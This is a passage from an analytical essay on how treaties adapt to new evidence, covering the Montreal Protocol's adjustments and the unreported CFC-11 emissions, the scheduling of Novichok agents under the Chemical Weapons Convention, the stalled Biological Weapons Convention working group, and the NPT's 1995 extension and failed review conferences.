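| Meeting | Adjustments | Amendment | Main additions by amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, June 1990 | 8 months | 25 months | More CFCs, two industrial solvents, a fund for developing countries |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | 10 months | 19 months | HCFCs and the pesticide methyl bromide |
| Vienna, December 1995 | 8 months | None | |
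| Montreal, September 1997 | 9 months | 26 months | Licences for imports and exports |
| Beijing, December 1999 | 8 months | 27 months | Bromochloromethane, limits on HCFC production |
| Montreal, September 2007 | 8 months | None | |
| Kigali, October 2016 | None | 27 months | Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) |
| Quito, November 2018 | 7 months | None | |

Adjustments take effect more than six months after the parties adopt them because the six-month period starts only when the UN sends its notice. The parties adopted the Vienna changes on 7 December 1995, for example, but the changes took effect on 5 August 1996 (United Nations, *Adoption of Adjustments*, 1996). Adding the six months of notice before the meeting, a party that wants a tighter limit has to wait at least 14 months or so, and longer if it has just missed an annual meeting.

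Kigali shows how much slower an amendment can be. HFCs, which industry adopted largely to replace CFCs and HCFCs, do not deplete ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. By 2016, their consumption was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). The treaty had helped create demand for a new pollutant, and its parties needed seven years of talks to agree on limits. Ten years after adoption, 175 of the 198 parties have ratified the amendment.

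The parties spent part of the seven years settling differences between countries. Most developed countries started cutting HFCs in 2019 and must reach an 85 per cent reduction by 2036. One group of developing countries started in 2024 and has until 2045 to reach 80 per cent, and another starts in 2028 and has until 2047 to reach 85 per cent. The secretariat expected that, without the amendment, annual HFC emissions would rise from the equivalent of 1.45 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2020 to 4.26 billion in 2050. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell the next year. Now that HFCs are on the list, the parties can tighten the HFC schedules by adjustment.

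### From a panel's finding to a new date

Article 6 provides for planned adaptation by requiring the parties to assess the control measures at least every four years, starting in 1990, and to convene expert panels at least a year before each assessment. One panel covers atmospheric science, another the effects of ozone loss on health and the environment, and a third, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, covers substitutes and costs.

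The deadlines for CFCs show how the reviews can work. In 1989 the first panels found that the Antarctic ozone layer could not return to its earlier state unless the world stopped emitting CFCs altogether. Based on those assessments, the parties meeting in London in June 1990 replaced the 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out by 2000. The Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), a US government copy of the decision, records that the change entered into force on 7 March 1991.

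Late in 1991, the science panel reported that ozone over the middle latitudes was thinning in spring and summer too, when people spend more time outdoors. In Copenhagen in November 1992, the parties brought the phase-out forward to 1996, though developing countries had until 2010. According to the *Montreal Protocol Handbook*, that adjustment bound all parties from 22 September 1993, about two years after the panel's report.

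The panel's finding was probably not the only cause. President George H. W. Bush had already announced in February 1992 that the United States would end most CFC production by the end of 1995. For the Americans, the Copenhagen decision mostly applied their own deadline to their competitors. The changes followed evidence, but by then some of the companies and governments that might have resisted them had an interest in a common rule.

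Most adjustments since then have been less dramatic. In 1995 the parties, again citing the Article 6 assessments, lowered one number from 3.1 to 2.8 in the formula that caps HCFC use in developed countries. *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* shows that the whole change was to replace "Three point one" with "Two point eight", and few legislatures would have prioritized ratifying a treaty for a change that small.

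### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

By 2010, every party was supposed to have stopped producing CFCs for uses that release them into the air. Some CFC-11 would still leak from old foam, but less each year, so its concentration in the atmosphere should have fallen faster and faster.

Montzka and colleagues found that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed, using air samples from remote stations run by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). The concentration fell by a steady 2.1 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 1.0 a year from mid-2015 to mid-2017. Three separate measuring systems showed the slowdown.

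The decline in CFC-11 could have slowed because changes in the upper atmosphere made the gas break down more slowly, so the team looked for other signs of new emissions. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by half, as it would if emissions in the north had risen. From 2013 onwards, autumn air at the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii that was high in CFC-11 was also high in industrial chemicals that eastern Asia emits in large amounts.

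Montzka and colleagues used a simple model of the atmosphere to estimate that annual emissions had risen by 13 gigagrams, plus or minus 5, from an earlier average of 54. More detailed models suggested that changes in air circulation might account for up to half of the apparent increase. Old foam was an unlikely source, because the share of the stored gas escaping each year would have had to double in 15 years. Demolition of old buildings would probably have raised emissions in rich countries first, but US emissions were falling. The remaining explanation was unreported new production.

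Rigby notes in *An unexpected rise in global CFC-11 emissions* that later data supported the result. In 2019, Rigby and other colleagues used stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 per cent of the rise to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already found Chinese foam makers who admitted to using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. Chinese authorities inspected factories and closed illegal plants, and global emissions fell to about 52 gigagrams in 2019, close to the level before the rise. Scientists never found the source of the rest of the increase.

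In simulations reported in *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions*, the extra CFC-11 had very little effect on ozone up to that point. The future effect could be larger because foam releases its gas over decades. If the producers had put about six times as much CFC-11 into foam as had already escaped, and then took ten years to stop, the ozone layer would recover about two years later than it otherwise would.

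No adjustment could have solved this problem, because the limit was already zero. Parties report their own production under the Protocol, and their reports showed almost none. The air measurements showed that the problem was compliance. Without them, the parties might have responded to a slower recovery by tightening limits on firms that were already obeying the rules. The measurements also gave Chinese officials a region to search and later confirmed that emissions had dropped. But the rise was published only about five years after it began, and the stations could locate emissions only in areas upwind of them.

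A similar gap now exists for HFC-23, a by-product of refrigerant manufacture and one of the strongest greenhouse gases under the treaty. Atmospheric measurements imply higher emissions than the parties report. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the parties met in Kigali in November 2026, where they asked the science panel for more analysis and encouraged countries to voluntarily share emissions data based on atmospheric measurements.

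### What adjustments do not reach

Factories may still make ozone-depleting chemicals as feedstocks, the raw materials for other products such as plastics. The drafters expected only about 0.5 per cent to leak, partly because of industry estimates and partly because leaks waste money. Winn reports that researchers now put the figure at about 3.6 per cent, about seven times as high. Feedstock use has also grown, so the exemption now allows far more leakage than its drafters intended.

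An international team that Winn describes calculated that ozone would return to its 1980 level in 2073 with leakage at 3.6 per cent, in 2066 at 0.5 per cent, and in 2065 with no leakage. Better seals and cleaner processes could therefore avoid seven of the eight years of delay, and a complete ban on feedstock use would avoid only one more.

Closing the exemption would probably require an amendment, because the exemption is part of the treaty's definition of "production" and Article 2(9) covers only the size and timing of cuts to production as defined. The parties could encourage plants to reduce leaks without changing the treaty, but this would not be binding.

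Chemicals outside the treaty raise the same difficulty. Hossaini, Chipperfield and colleagues (2017), in *The increasing threat to stratospheric ozone from dichloromethane*, warned that dichloromethane, an uncontrolled industrial solvent, was doing increasing damage to ozone. *Rapid increase in dichloromethane emissions from China inferred through atmospheric observations* later estimated that if emissions stayed near their 2019 level, Antarctic ozone would recover about five years later than with no dichloromethane emissions. That delay would be at least as long as the one from illegal CFC-11, even though producing dichloromethane does not violate the treaty.

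### The latest assessment and decisions

The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the 2022 assessment expected ozone to return to 1980 levels by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The 2006 assessment had expected ozone-destroying chlorine in the stratosphere over the middle latitudes to return to its 1980 level in 2049, but the 2022 assessment moved that date to 2066. The University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery* attributes this 17-year change partly to revised modelling and partly to unexpected emissions.

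The science panel has published the executive summary of its 2026 assessment, and the full report is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). The assessment also covers the newer question of how spraying particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet would affect ozone.

A review every four years suits this risk because single years can mislead. The 2025 ozone hole was small and brief, but the 2026 one was the seventh largest since satellite records began in 1979, averaging 25 million square kilometres during its peak season. The Ozone Secretariat reports that scientists attribute its size to an unusually strong ring of cold winds around Antarctica and consider the ozone layer's recovery still on track. Under a rule tied to the size of each year's hole, 2025 would have counted as a success and 2026 as a failure.

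The parties made 22 decisions at their November 2026 meeting, but could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations, mainly in the global South, or on stronger measures against illegal trade. They also decided that the technical committee on foams, the main use of CFC-11, would normally report only every two years. Two months earlier, *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (Arete News, 2026) had reported a WMO warning that the world was losing its ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery. If the parties neglect monitoring while the treaty seems to be working, they could have a fast procedure for tightening limits but less evidence to use in it.

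The parties also agreed to provide $695 million for 2027 to 2029 to the fund that helps developing countries comply, including $335 million unspent from earlier years. The technology panel had estimated the need at $1.23 to $1.69 billion, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported. The secretariat calls the package adequate. If it is not, developing countries will be less willing to accept faster cuts, and they can block them under the double-majority rule.

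### Was ozone an easy case?

The parties arguably had an unusually manageable problem. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. Those companies could expect to sell the replacements, and CFCs were a minor part of the economy. The parties may have accepted a fast procedure only because nobody powerful stood to lose much from it.

The objection is strongest for the early years, although substitutes were less ready than the skeptics suggest. In 1987, producers had no commercial replacement for CFCs in several major uses, and the prospect of tighter limits gave them a reason to develop some. On HFCs, the secretariat's explanation partly supports the skeptics. The secretariat says the treaty's method suited these gases because many uses already had substitutes. Medical inhalers and aircraft fire suppression still lack fully adequate ones. The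 illegal CFC-11 is a different kind of evidence, because many of its buyers were small foam makers, which were much harder to supervise than DuPont.

Methyl bromide provides a better test, because the farmers who fumigated soil with it often had no equally good alternative. The parties adjusted its phase-out in developed countries twice. In 1995 they set a date of 2010, and in 1997 they moved it up to 2005. But they also allowed exemptions for critical uses, and in 2005 they let the United States keep using more than a third of the amount it had used in 1991. Many farmers stopped only when they found alternatives, and the exemptions shrank over the following decade as they did.

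## Broad bans and technical lists in the biological and chemical weapons conventions

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 each ban a whole category of weapons, defined by purpose, while the Montreal Protocol controls only listed substances. Neither ban needs updating when someone invents a new poison or germ. The chemical convention also has lists that inspectors use to decide where to look. The two treaties differ greatly in how well they allow violations to be detected.

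### A ban defined by purpose

Lawyers call this kind of definition the general purpose criterion. Article II of the chemical convention, which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) administers, counts every toxic chemical as a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and even then only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its chemical action on life processes, whatever its origin or method of production. The permitted purposes are law enforcement, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that do not depend on toxicity, and peaceful purposes such as industry, farming and medicine.

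Article I of the biological convention uses a similar test, banning germs, other biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective, disease-preventing or other peaceful purposes.

Under the criterion, a state cannot defend a weapon by arguing that its ingredient is new or missing from a list. The attackers who used an unlisted nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in 2018 still broke the ban, as Chemistry World explained, and so did those who used a common industrial gas as a weapon in Syria.

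A broad ban requires judgement about what the owner intends and how much is too much. A factory may have a good reason to store tonnes of a poisonous raw material, while an army with the same amount would have to explain why it needed it. Quantities are a much weaker guide in biology, because a laboratory can grow a large stock from a small sample within days. An inspector who found only the sample would learn little about what its owner planned.

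### What a listing adds

The chemical convention reduces the need for judgement by sorting the most worrying chemicals into three lists, or schedules, in its Annex on Chemicals. Article II states that the schedules exist for verification, so they do not limit the ban. Under the criteria reproduced by the OPCW (2019), Schedule 1, the strictest, covers chemicals that have a history as weapons or carry a high risk for another reason, such as a structure close to that of a listed agent. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but have some ordinary uses, and Schedule 3 covers those that industry makes in bulk.

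Once a chemical is on Schedule 1, a state may keep it only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection, and may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total. The OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) sets out the other duties. A state must describe a new facility to the secretariat at least 180 days before work begins there, agree on terms for inspecting it, and admit inspectors for a first visit. Every year it must report the facility's past and planned activities. It must also report any transfer of the chemical to another member state. Few countries do such work, and the OPCW (2026) lists 24 that declared planned activities for 2026.

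Industrial plants that handle the less dangerous chemicals have lighter duties. According to India's national authority for the treaty, the NACWC, a plant generally becomes subject to inspection at about ten times the quantity that requires a declaration.

Because of these duties, inspectors who find a Schedule 1 chemical at an undeclared site can record a breach without proving what anyone meant to do with it. For an unlisted chemical, they would have to argue from its purpose and amount, which is much harder, and they would have less reason to be at the site.

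### Two ways to change the chemical convention

*Article XV Amendments*, the part of the treaty on revision, makes the main text very hard to change. A third of the parties must first support holding a special conference. A majority of all parties, at least 97 of the 193, must then vote for the amendment there, with none voting against, and every state that voted for it must ratify it.

Changes to the schedules follow a simpler procedure that requires no ratification. Any party may send a proposal to the OPCW's Director-General, who has 60 days to assess its consequences. The Executive Council of 41 member states has 90 days to recommend accepting or rejecting the proposal. If no party objects to the recommendation within another 90 days, it stands. An approved change normally enters into force 180 days after the Director-General notifies the parties. If the Council and the parties use all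 the time allowed and nobody objects, the process takes about a year.

If a state objects, the proposal goes to the next annual conference of all the parties, where two-thirds of those voting can adopt it if the conference fails to reach consensus. The result binds every party, including the state that objected, which could have exempted itself under an opt-out procedure. In this respect the procedure resembles an adjustment under the Montreal Protocol, but it can add new chemicals as well as change the treatment of those already covered.

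The drafters limited the simpler amendment procedure to administrative or technical matters in the other annexes, and they entirely excluded the rules on challenge inspections, the short-notice visits that one party can demand of another. The parties can therefore update the lists fairly easily, but none of them can use the procedure to reduce its exposure to a surprise inspection.

### From Salisbury to the schedules

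For 22 years, nobody successfully used the procedure to change the schedules. On 4 March 2018, attackers in Salisbury poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer, and his daughter with a Novichok nerve agent. These agents were older than the convention. The Soviet Union had developed them during the Cold War, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*. Britain charged two Russian nationals, and Russia denied responsibility. A local woman, Dawn Sturgess, later died after her partner found a discarded bottle of the nerve agent.

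On 16 October 2018, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of novichok agents to Schedule 1. On 30 November, Russia submitted a rival proposal covering five groups. McLeish reports in *Use of novichok agents* that the Executive Council recommended the three-country proposal on 14 January 2019, exactly 90 days after it arrived. Russia dissociated itself from the consensus, which no Council member had done before, but did not force a vote. Its ambassador complained that Russia had supplied over 300 pages on several hundred compounds, and called the narrower proposal politically motivated.

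The Russian list caused a technical disagreement. Britain accepted the first four groups, though it noted that the fourth was unrelated to the Salisbury poison, and agreed with the OPCW secretariat that the fifth did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. On 25 February the Council declined to recommend the Russian proposals. Russia's ambassador blamed secret Western research, and Canada's ambassador replied that Russia had rejected a way to reach consensus. On 9 April, Russia objected to the first recommendation and Burundi to the second, so both proposals went to the annual conference.

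Russia dropped its fifth group on 24 September 2019, which opened the way for a deal, according to McLeish's *Chemical arms control and disarmament*. On 27 November the parties adopted both proposals together by consensus. *The 24th Conference of States Parties* (2019), Richard Guthrie's daily reports for CBW Events, describes a single fall of the gavel and spontaneous applause. Under the compromise, Western governments accepted a group unrelated to the attack and Russia accepted a listing it had first opposed. According to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022), the decision added three families of chemicals and one individual chemical to the annex, the first change to it since the convention entered into force.

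The Director-General notified the parties on 10 December 2019, and the listing took effect on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the attack and almost 20 months after the first proposal. The two objections account for about eight months of the delay. The OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019) noted that no state had to ratify the change. A state that disliked the outcome could not keep the old list.

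Specialists had known the chemistry of these agents for decades, but in 2018 it became politically harder to leave them off the list. The parties were therefore responding to public pressure as well as to evidence. Technical criteria still influenced the result, because the parties did not add the group of chemicals that failed to meet them.

The convention allows new chemicals to be added to its schedules but has no specific rules for laboratories already working with them, so the secretariat had to build transitional rules from provisions written for other situations. A state with an existing undeclared facility had until 2 October 2020 to report it. The state's first annual report on past work had to cover only the period from 7 June, not earlier research on the new chemicals.

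In August 2020, less than three months after the listing took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny. The OPCW found a nerve agent similar in structure to the newly listed families but not itself on the schedules. Chemists can vary a molecule faster than governments can list the variants, so the general purpose criterion remained necessary even right after an update. However, the criterion did not make Russia cooperate. In its *Condition 10(C) Report*, the US government complained that Russia had not substantively answered formal questions from 45 states about the attack.

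### Narrowing an exception by vote

Some disputes are about what the treaty means, and no list can settle them. The chemical convention permits toxic chemicals for "law enforcement including domestic riot control", a phrase that could cover tear gas or something much more dangerous. CBW Events explains that the negotiators deliberately accepted such ambiguities as compromises, because they could not have agreed on a text without them.

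The main worry was drugs that act on the central nervous system, such as sedatives and anaesthetics, released as an aerosol. In 2002, Russian forces ended a hostage siege in a Moscow theatre by pumping in such a drug, and more than 120 hostages died, nearly all from its effects. Whoever releases an aerosol in a crowded room cannot control each person's dose the way a doctor can. In 2003 the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board judged it unlikely that researchers would find a compound with a sufficient margin between the dose that incapacitates and the dose that kills. By 2008 the board was also concerned that drug research was producing many new compounds that acted very selectively on the nervous system.

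Diplomats then spent years on terminology. The older label "incapacitants" was too broad, and in 2014 Australia proposed referring instead to chemicals that act on the central nervous system. Australia, Switzerland and the United States eventually drafted a decision, which the Swiss government's *Understanding regarding the aerosolized use of central nervous system-acting chemicals* (2021) presented as a way to strengthen a norm under pressure. The decision had 52 co-sponsors, according to the OPCW (2021).

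On 1 December 2021, the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention adopted the OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) by 85 votes to 10. It records an understanding that aerosolised use of these chemicals is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. It also recalls that the treaty's prohibitions extend beyond the listed chemicals. The parties thus adapted the convention by interpretation, without amending its text.

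Russia voted against the decision. Its ambassador told TASS, the Russian state news agency, that the decision contradicted the convention and did not specify which chemicals it covered. He put the number of such chemicals at about 10,000, many of them used in farming and medicine. The decision concerns only one way of using the chemicals for one purpose, so it does not affect a hospital that gives an anaesthetic, and this weakens his second complaint. His procedural complaint, that the decision contradicted the convention, is harder to dismiss. The delegation of the State of Palestine (2021) abstained on principle but said it did not oppose the aim.

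The same text would have failed as an amendment, because fewer than half of the 193 parties (85) voted for it and because ten voted against. It passed easily as an interpretation, with almost nine-tenths of the votes in favor, excluding abstentions. But if a minority of the membership can narrow an exception this way, a minority could also widen one later, and the states that lost the vote can deny that it binds them. The decision made offenders easier to condemn by removing a legal excuse, but it added no declarations or inspections to make them easier to find.

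The vote had both scientific and political causes. The advisory board had been raising the issue for 18 years, and the US report attributes the American effort partly to suspicions that Russia and Iran were developing such chemicals for offensive use.

### A biological ban without inspectors

The biological convention has an equally broad ban but no schedules, no inspectorate and no standing scientific panels like those of the ozone treaty. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where five countries hold a veto. Members exchange annual reports on matters such as high-security laboratories, but nobody verifies the reports. Rhodes and Kemp observe that universities and science academies usefully track new research for the convention, although their work can lack the legitimacy of a formal process.

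The Biological Weapons Convention's worst known failure came early, when the Soviet Union joined the treaty and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The Soviet Union was one of the three governments entrusted with the treaty's official copies. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. The treaty already banned every part of that work, so better wording would not have prevented it.

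From the mid-1990s, the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to laboratories. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that the measures would not catch a determined violator and would expose biodefence work and commercial secrets. The negotiators worked by consensus, so this ended the talks. The American objection had some merit, because the same fermenter can make a vaccine or a weapon and a violator can clean it before visitors arrive. But the parties lost the chance to start with modest checks and improve them.

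That leaves a review conference about every five years, where the parties can agree on how they interpret the treaty and plan work for the years until the next one. Because they decide by consensus, a single objection can leave a review without any result.

### The working group and its science mechanism

The ninth review conference of the Biological Weapons Convention, in 2022, created a working group to strengthen the convention. The group covers seven topics, including verification, and its mandate includes "possible legally-binding measures" (United Nations, 2026). Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the conference, later said it had broken a 21-year deadlock.

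The conference also asked for two new bodies, one to review relevant science and one to support international cooperation in peaceful biology, but it did not establish either. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) repeats the 2022 wording, in which the parties decide "to develop with a view to establishing" a mechanism. The parties then had to wait for the group's recommendations.

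CBW Events' *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025) reports that the draft design for the science body borrows from the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board. Experts would serve in a personal capacity and declare conflicts of interest, and temporary groups could study particular subjects. The body could advise on new science but not inspect laboratories. By August 2026, delegates had agreed that a review group would report to the parties every year and that each review conference would receive a compilation covering five years. If adopted, this arrangement would be a form of planned adaptation.

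Delegates cite rapid advances in biology and AI as reasons to hurry. The group's chair, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, opened the August session by referring to reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature.

Progress has still been slow. The group failed to adopt its report in December 2025, which Guthrie (2025) noted reduced the pressure on that year's meeting of the parties. Two months later, according to CBW Events' *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice* (2026), Russia's delegation described the negotiations as only a "first reading" of the text, a view the chair rejected. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that 93.5 per cent of the text had been agreed at least informally by the end of August. But no state is bound by any paragraph until all states accept the whole report.

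The hardest of the remaining disputes, which have little to do with science, is over export controls. Some importing countries want to be able to challenge refusals to sell them biological equipment and materials, while exporting countries want to keep the decision to themselves. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) also singles out this disagreement. The dispute affects the science body because the delegations treat the two proposed mechanisms as a package, so a government that is content with the plan for scientific advice can still delay it to win concessions on trade.

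Iran and Russia have raised the broadest objections in recent sessions, but they are not the only holdouts. In August the United States alone declined to join a compromise on the geographical and gender balance of the experts, and it opposed letting the cooperation fund take money from donors outside the treaty. The chair set aside the larger questions of whether the new bodies would themselves have to act by consensus and how much authority the annual meetings of the parties would have.

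The working group on the Biological Weapons Convention began its last scheduled session in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish. In a message to the opening, UN Secretary-General António Guterres noted that the convention still had no permanent body to assess science and no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). Even a full agreement would leave verification to further talks in another working group.

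An agreed report would go to the tenth review conference in 2027. The chair has warned that unless the parties find a way to put the report's decisions into effect there, some might have to wait for the eleventh conference, in 2032. A scientific panel that the parties first requested in 2022 could then take ten years to set up. Bencini feared that the process could collapse without a deal. Some individual delegates have begun to wonder about moving part of the work to the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which has no clause on peaceful cooperation to bargain over.

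### What consensus protects

A ban can cover new scientific developments even when the means of enforcing it have not kept up. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention decide by consensus, so one government can prevent them from adopting any way to check compliance.

There is a serious case for requiring consensus. About 190 states belong to the biological convention, and a disarmament treaty is most useful when it includes the countries that could build the weapon. A government that expects to be outvoted on inspections of its laboratories may leave, or stay and refuse to admit inspectors. Consensus also stops a majority from weakening the ban with exceptions. CBW Events adds that biological weapons have not spread as widely as many commentators feared, and gives the convention much of the credit. The convention's effect is hard to judge, since nobody verifies that states have no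 such weapons.

Experience with the chemical convention gives some evidence on the other side. In June 2018 its parties voted, over strong opposition, to let the OPCW identify those responsible for chemical attacks. The opponents, including Russia, China, Iran and Syria, said that such votes could damage disarmament treaties in the long run. The next year they voted against the budget that funded the work and lost by 106 to 19. The 2018 review conference also ended without an agreed report. But the convention still had 193 parties at the end of 2019, and no state had withdrawn. Eighteen months is a short test, however, and a state accused of using chemical weapons might stay partly because leaving would look like an admission of guilt.

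Guthrie, writing for CBW Events, made the strongest argument against requiring consensus, which is that a state breaking a treaty will never join a consensus to act on the breach. The parties may therefore have to choose between agreement and enforcement. Russia, which lost those votes, still negotiated over the Novichok listing and accepted a compromise, perhaps partly because it knew that two-thirds of the conference could adopt a listing without it.

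Under the chemical convention, a single vote can block an amendment to the ban, but a large majority can update the lists that inspectors use. The biological convention could make a similar division, keeping consensus for its prohibition but letting a majority appoint experts or revise reporting forms. Its parties would have to agree to this change by consensus.

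## Nuclear treaties with fixed terms and fixed definitions

The conventions on biological and chemical weapons have no end date. Some nuclear treaties are permanent and others have a fixed term, so the two approaches can be compared. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, began with a term of 25 years and became permanent in 1995. New START, a US-Russian treaty of 2010 on long-range nuclear weapons, had a ten-year term that the two sides could extend once. It expired in February 2026 and nothing has replaced it.

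### A definition tied to 1967

The NPT divides its roughly 190 members into two classes by date. Article IX, reproduced on the UNODA page *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China qualify. The other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. In return, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and all parties promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

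Nine states now have nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Because of the cutoff date, India could join only by giving up its weapons. The date is fixed for a good reason, since a later one would reward a state for having built a bomb and encourage others to build one before the next revision. But it also leaves four of the nine arsenals unrestrained by the treaty, which is a serious case of drift.

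Governments have changed how they treat India without amending the definition. In 1995 the parties endorsed the principle that a country should accept safeguards (inspections and accounting) on all its nuclear material before importing nuclear technology. Many suppliers ignored this principle after the United States began pushing in 2005 for wider nuclear cooperation with India, according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT in 1995*.

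Moving the date would require an amendment, which is nearly impossible. A majority of all parties must approve it, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every party on the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The Board has 35 seats, so more than 30 governments normally have a veto. The same states must also ratify the amendment before it takes effect, which gives them a second chance to block it. The parties have never amended the treaty. Leaving is much easier, since a state needs only to give three months' notice and explain which extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

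### The bargain of 1995

The drafters left the treaty's duration open. Article X required a conference after 25 years to decide, by majority, whether the treaty would continue indefinitely or for one or more further fixed periods. The conference could not end the treaty immediately. The initial 25 years are the fixed term in Koremenos's case study.

The five nuclear-weapon states wanted to extend the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) permanently. For many other states, the coming decision on extension was a rare moment when those five needed something from them. In January 1995, the South African diplomat Peter Goosen presented a legal analysis that identified another option, in which the treaty would run in successive periods and the parties would vote before each new one. The Arms Control Association's *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference* describes how the idea gained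 support among delegations that wanted a way to press the nuclear-weapon states to disarm. South Africa eventually backed indefinite extension, with commitments attached.

On 11 May 1995 the conference made the treaty permanent without a vote. Rauf and Johnson's 1995 account of the meeting lists two other decisions that the parties adopted with the extension. One set out principles and objectives, including a nuclear test ban treaty by 1996. The other strengthened the reviews that the parties hold every five years. A separate resolution called for a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. Arab states say they agreed to the extension because of this resolution, according to UNIDIR's *1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference adopts resolution*.

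The parties disagreed from the start about how firmly these promises were tied to the treaty's permanence. Rauf and Johnson call the decisions "interlinked but not conditional". The conference president, Dhanapala (2000), described them as a politically binding package. Iran's ambassador went further, calling the result a "conditional indefinite extension", according to the Acronym Institute. Legally, the treaty stayed permanent whether or not anyone kept the promises. Diplomats finished the test ban in 1996, but it has never entered into force, and the Middle East still has no such zone.

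The nuclear-weapon states gained most. *A subtle call to greatness*, a scholarly article on American power, argues that the US delegation outmanoeuvred a large majority of the world's states. Dhanapala gives a milder account, recalling that the parties skipped a vote once an overwhelming majority clearly favoured making the treaty permanent. Both accounts can be right, since some of that majority had little room to refuse. Tariq Rauf recalled in an interview (Rauf and Onderco) that Mexico had been a strong voice for disarmament but did not want to oppose Washington after the United States rescued the peso.

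Non-nuclear states lost the chance to withhold an extension, but that threat was never very credible because letting the treaty lapse would also have freed their neighbours to build bombs. An essay in InDepthNews' *1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference in Retrospect* warned at the time that making the two classes permanent would lead more and more states to seek nuclear weapons. That has mostly not happened, and North Korea is the only state to have left the treaty and tested a bomb. Many non-nuclear states put their effort into a separate 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

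### Reviews that end without agreement

After 1995 the five-yearly review conference became the main place to hold the nuclear-weapon states to their promises. The parties work by consensus there and have often failed to reach it. Two of the four conferences before the extension, those of 1975 and 1985, ended with an agreed declaration, according to Reaching Critical Will's *History of the NPT 1975-1995*. Only two of the six since then did, those of 2000 and 2010. This decline is too small to blame on the treaty's permanent extension.

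The last three conferences failed. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed meeting on the Middle East zone. In 2022, months after invading Ukraine, Russia objected to references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant. The 2026 conference ended on 22 May after four weeks, and its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the eight-page draft forward for adoption because he saw no consensus.

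Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) traces much of the conference's failure to one sentence in the draft, that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons." Diplomats told its reporters that the US delegation insisted on keeping the reference to Iran. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the drafters had removed a passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. Chernenko's *«Уже в течение первых недель выявились острые, а порой неразрешимые противоречия»* (2026) reports that Andrei Belousov, the head of Russia's delegation, blamed the actions of Israel and the United States.

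*The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) concludes that NPT review conferences can't ignore regional issues but should not focus on them. That might help states agree on a final document, but they disagree about more than the Middle East. *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

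None of the three failures changed anyone's legal obligations, because the treaty no longer depends on its reviews. Under the successive periods that Goosen described, the parties would have had to vote periodically to keep the treaty in force. They would have needed only a majority, so Iran and the United States could not have ended it by disagreeing over a sentence. But every vote would have given dissatisfied states a chance to demand concessions, some presumably unrelated to nuclear weapons.

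### Inspectors after Iraq

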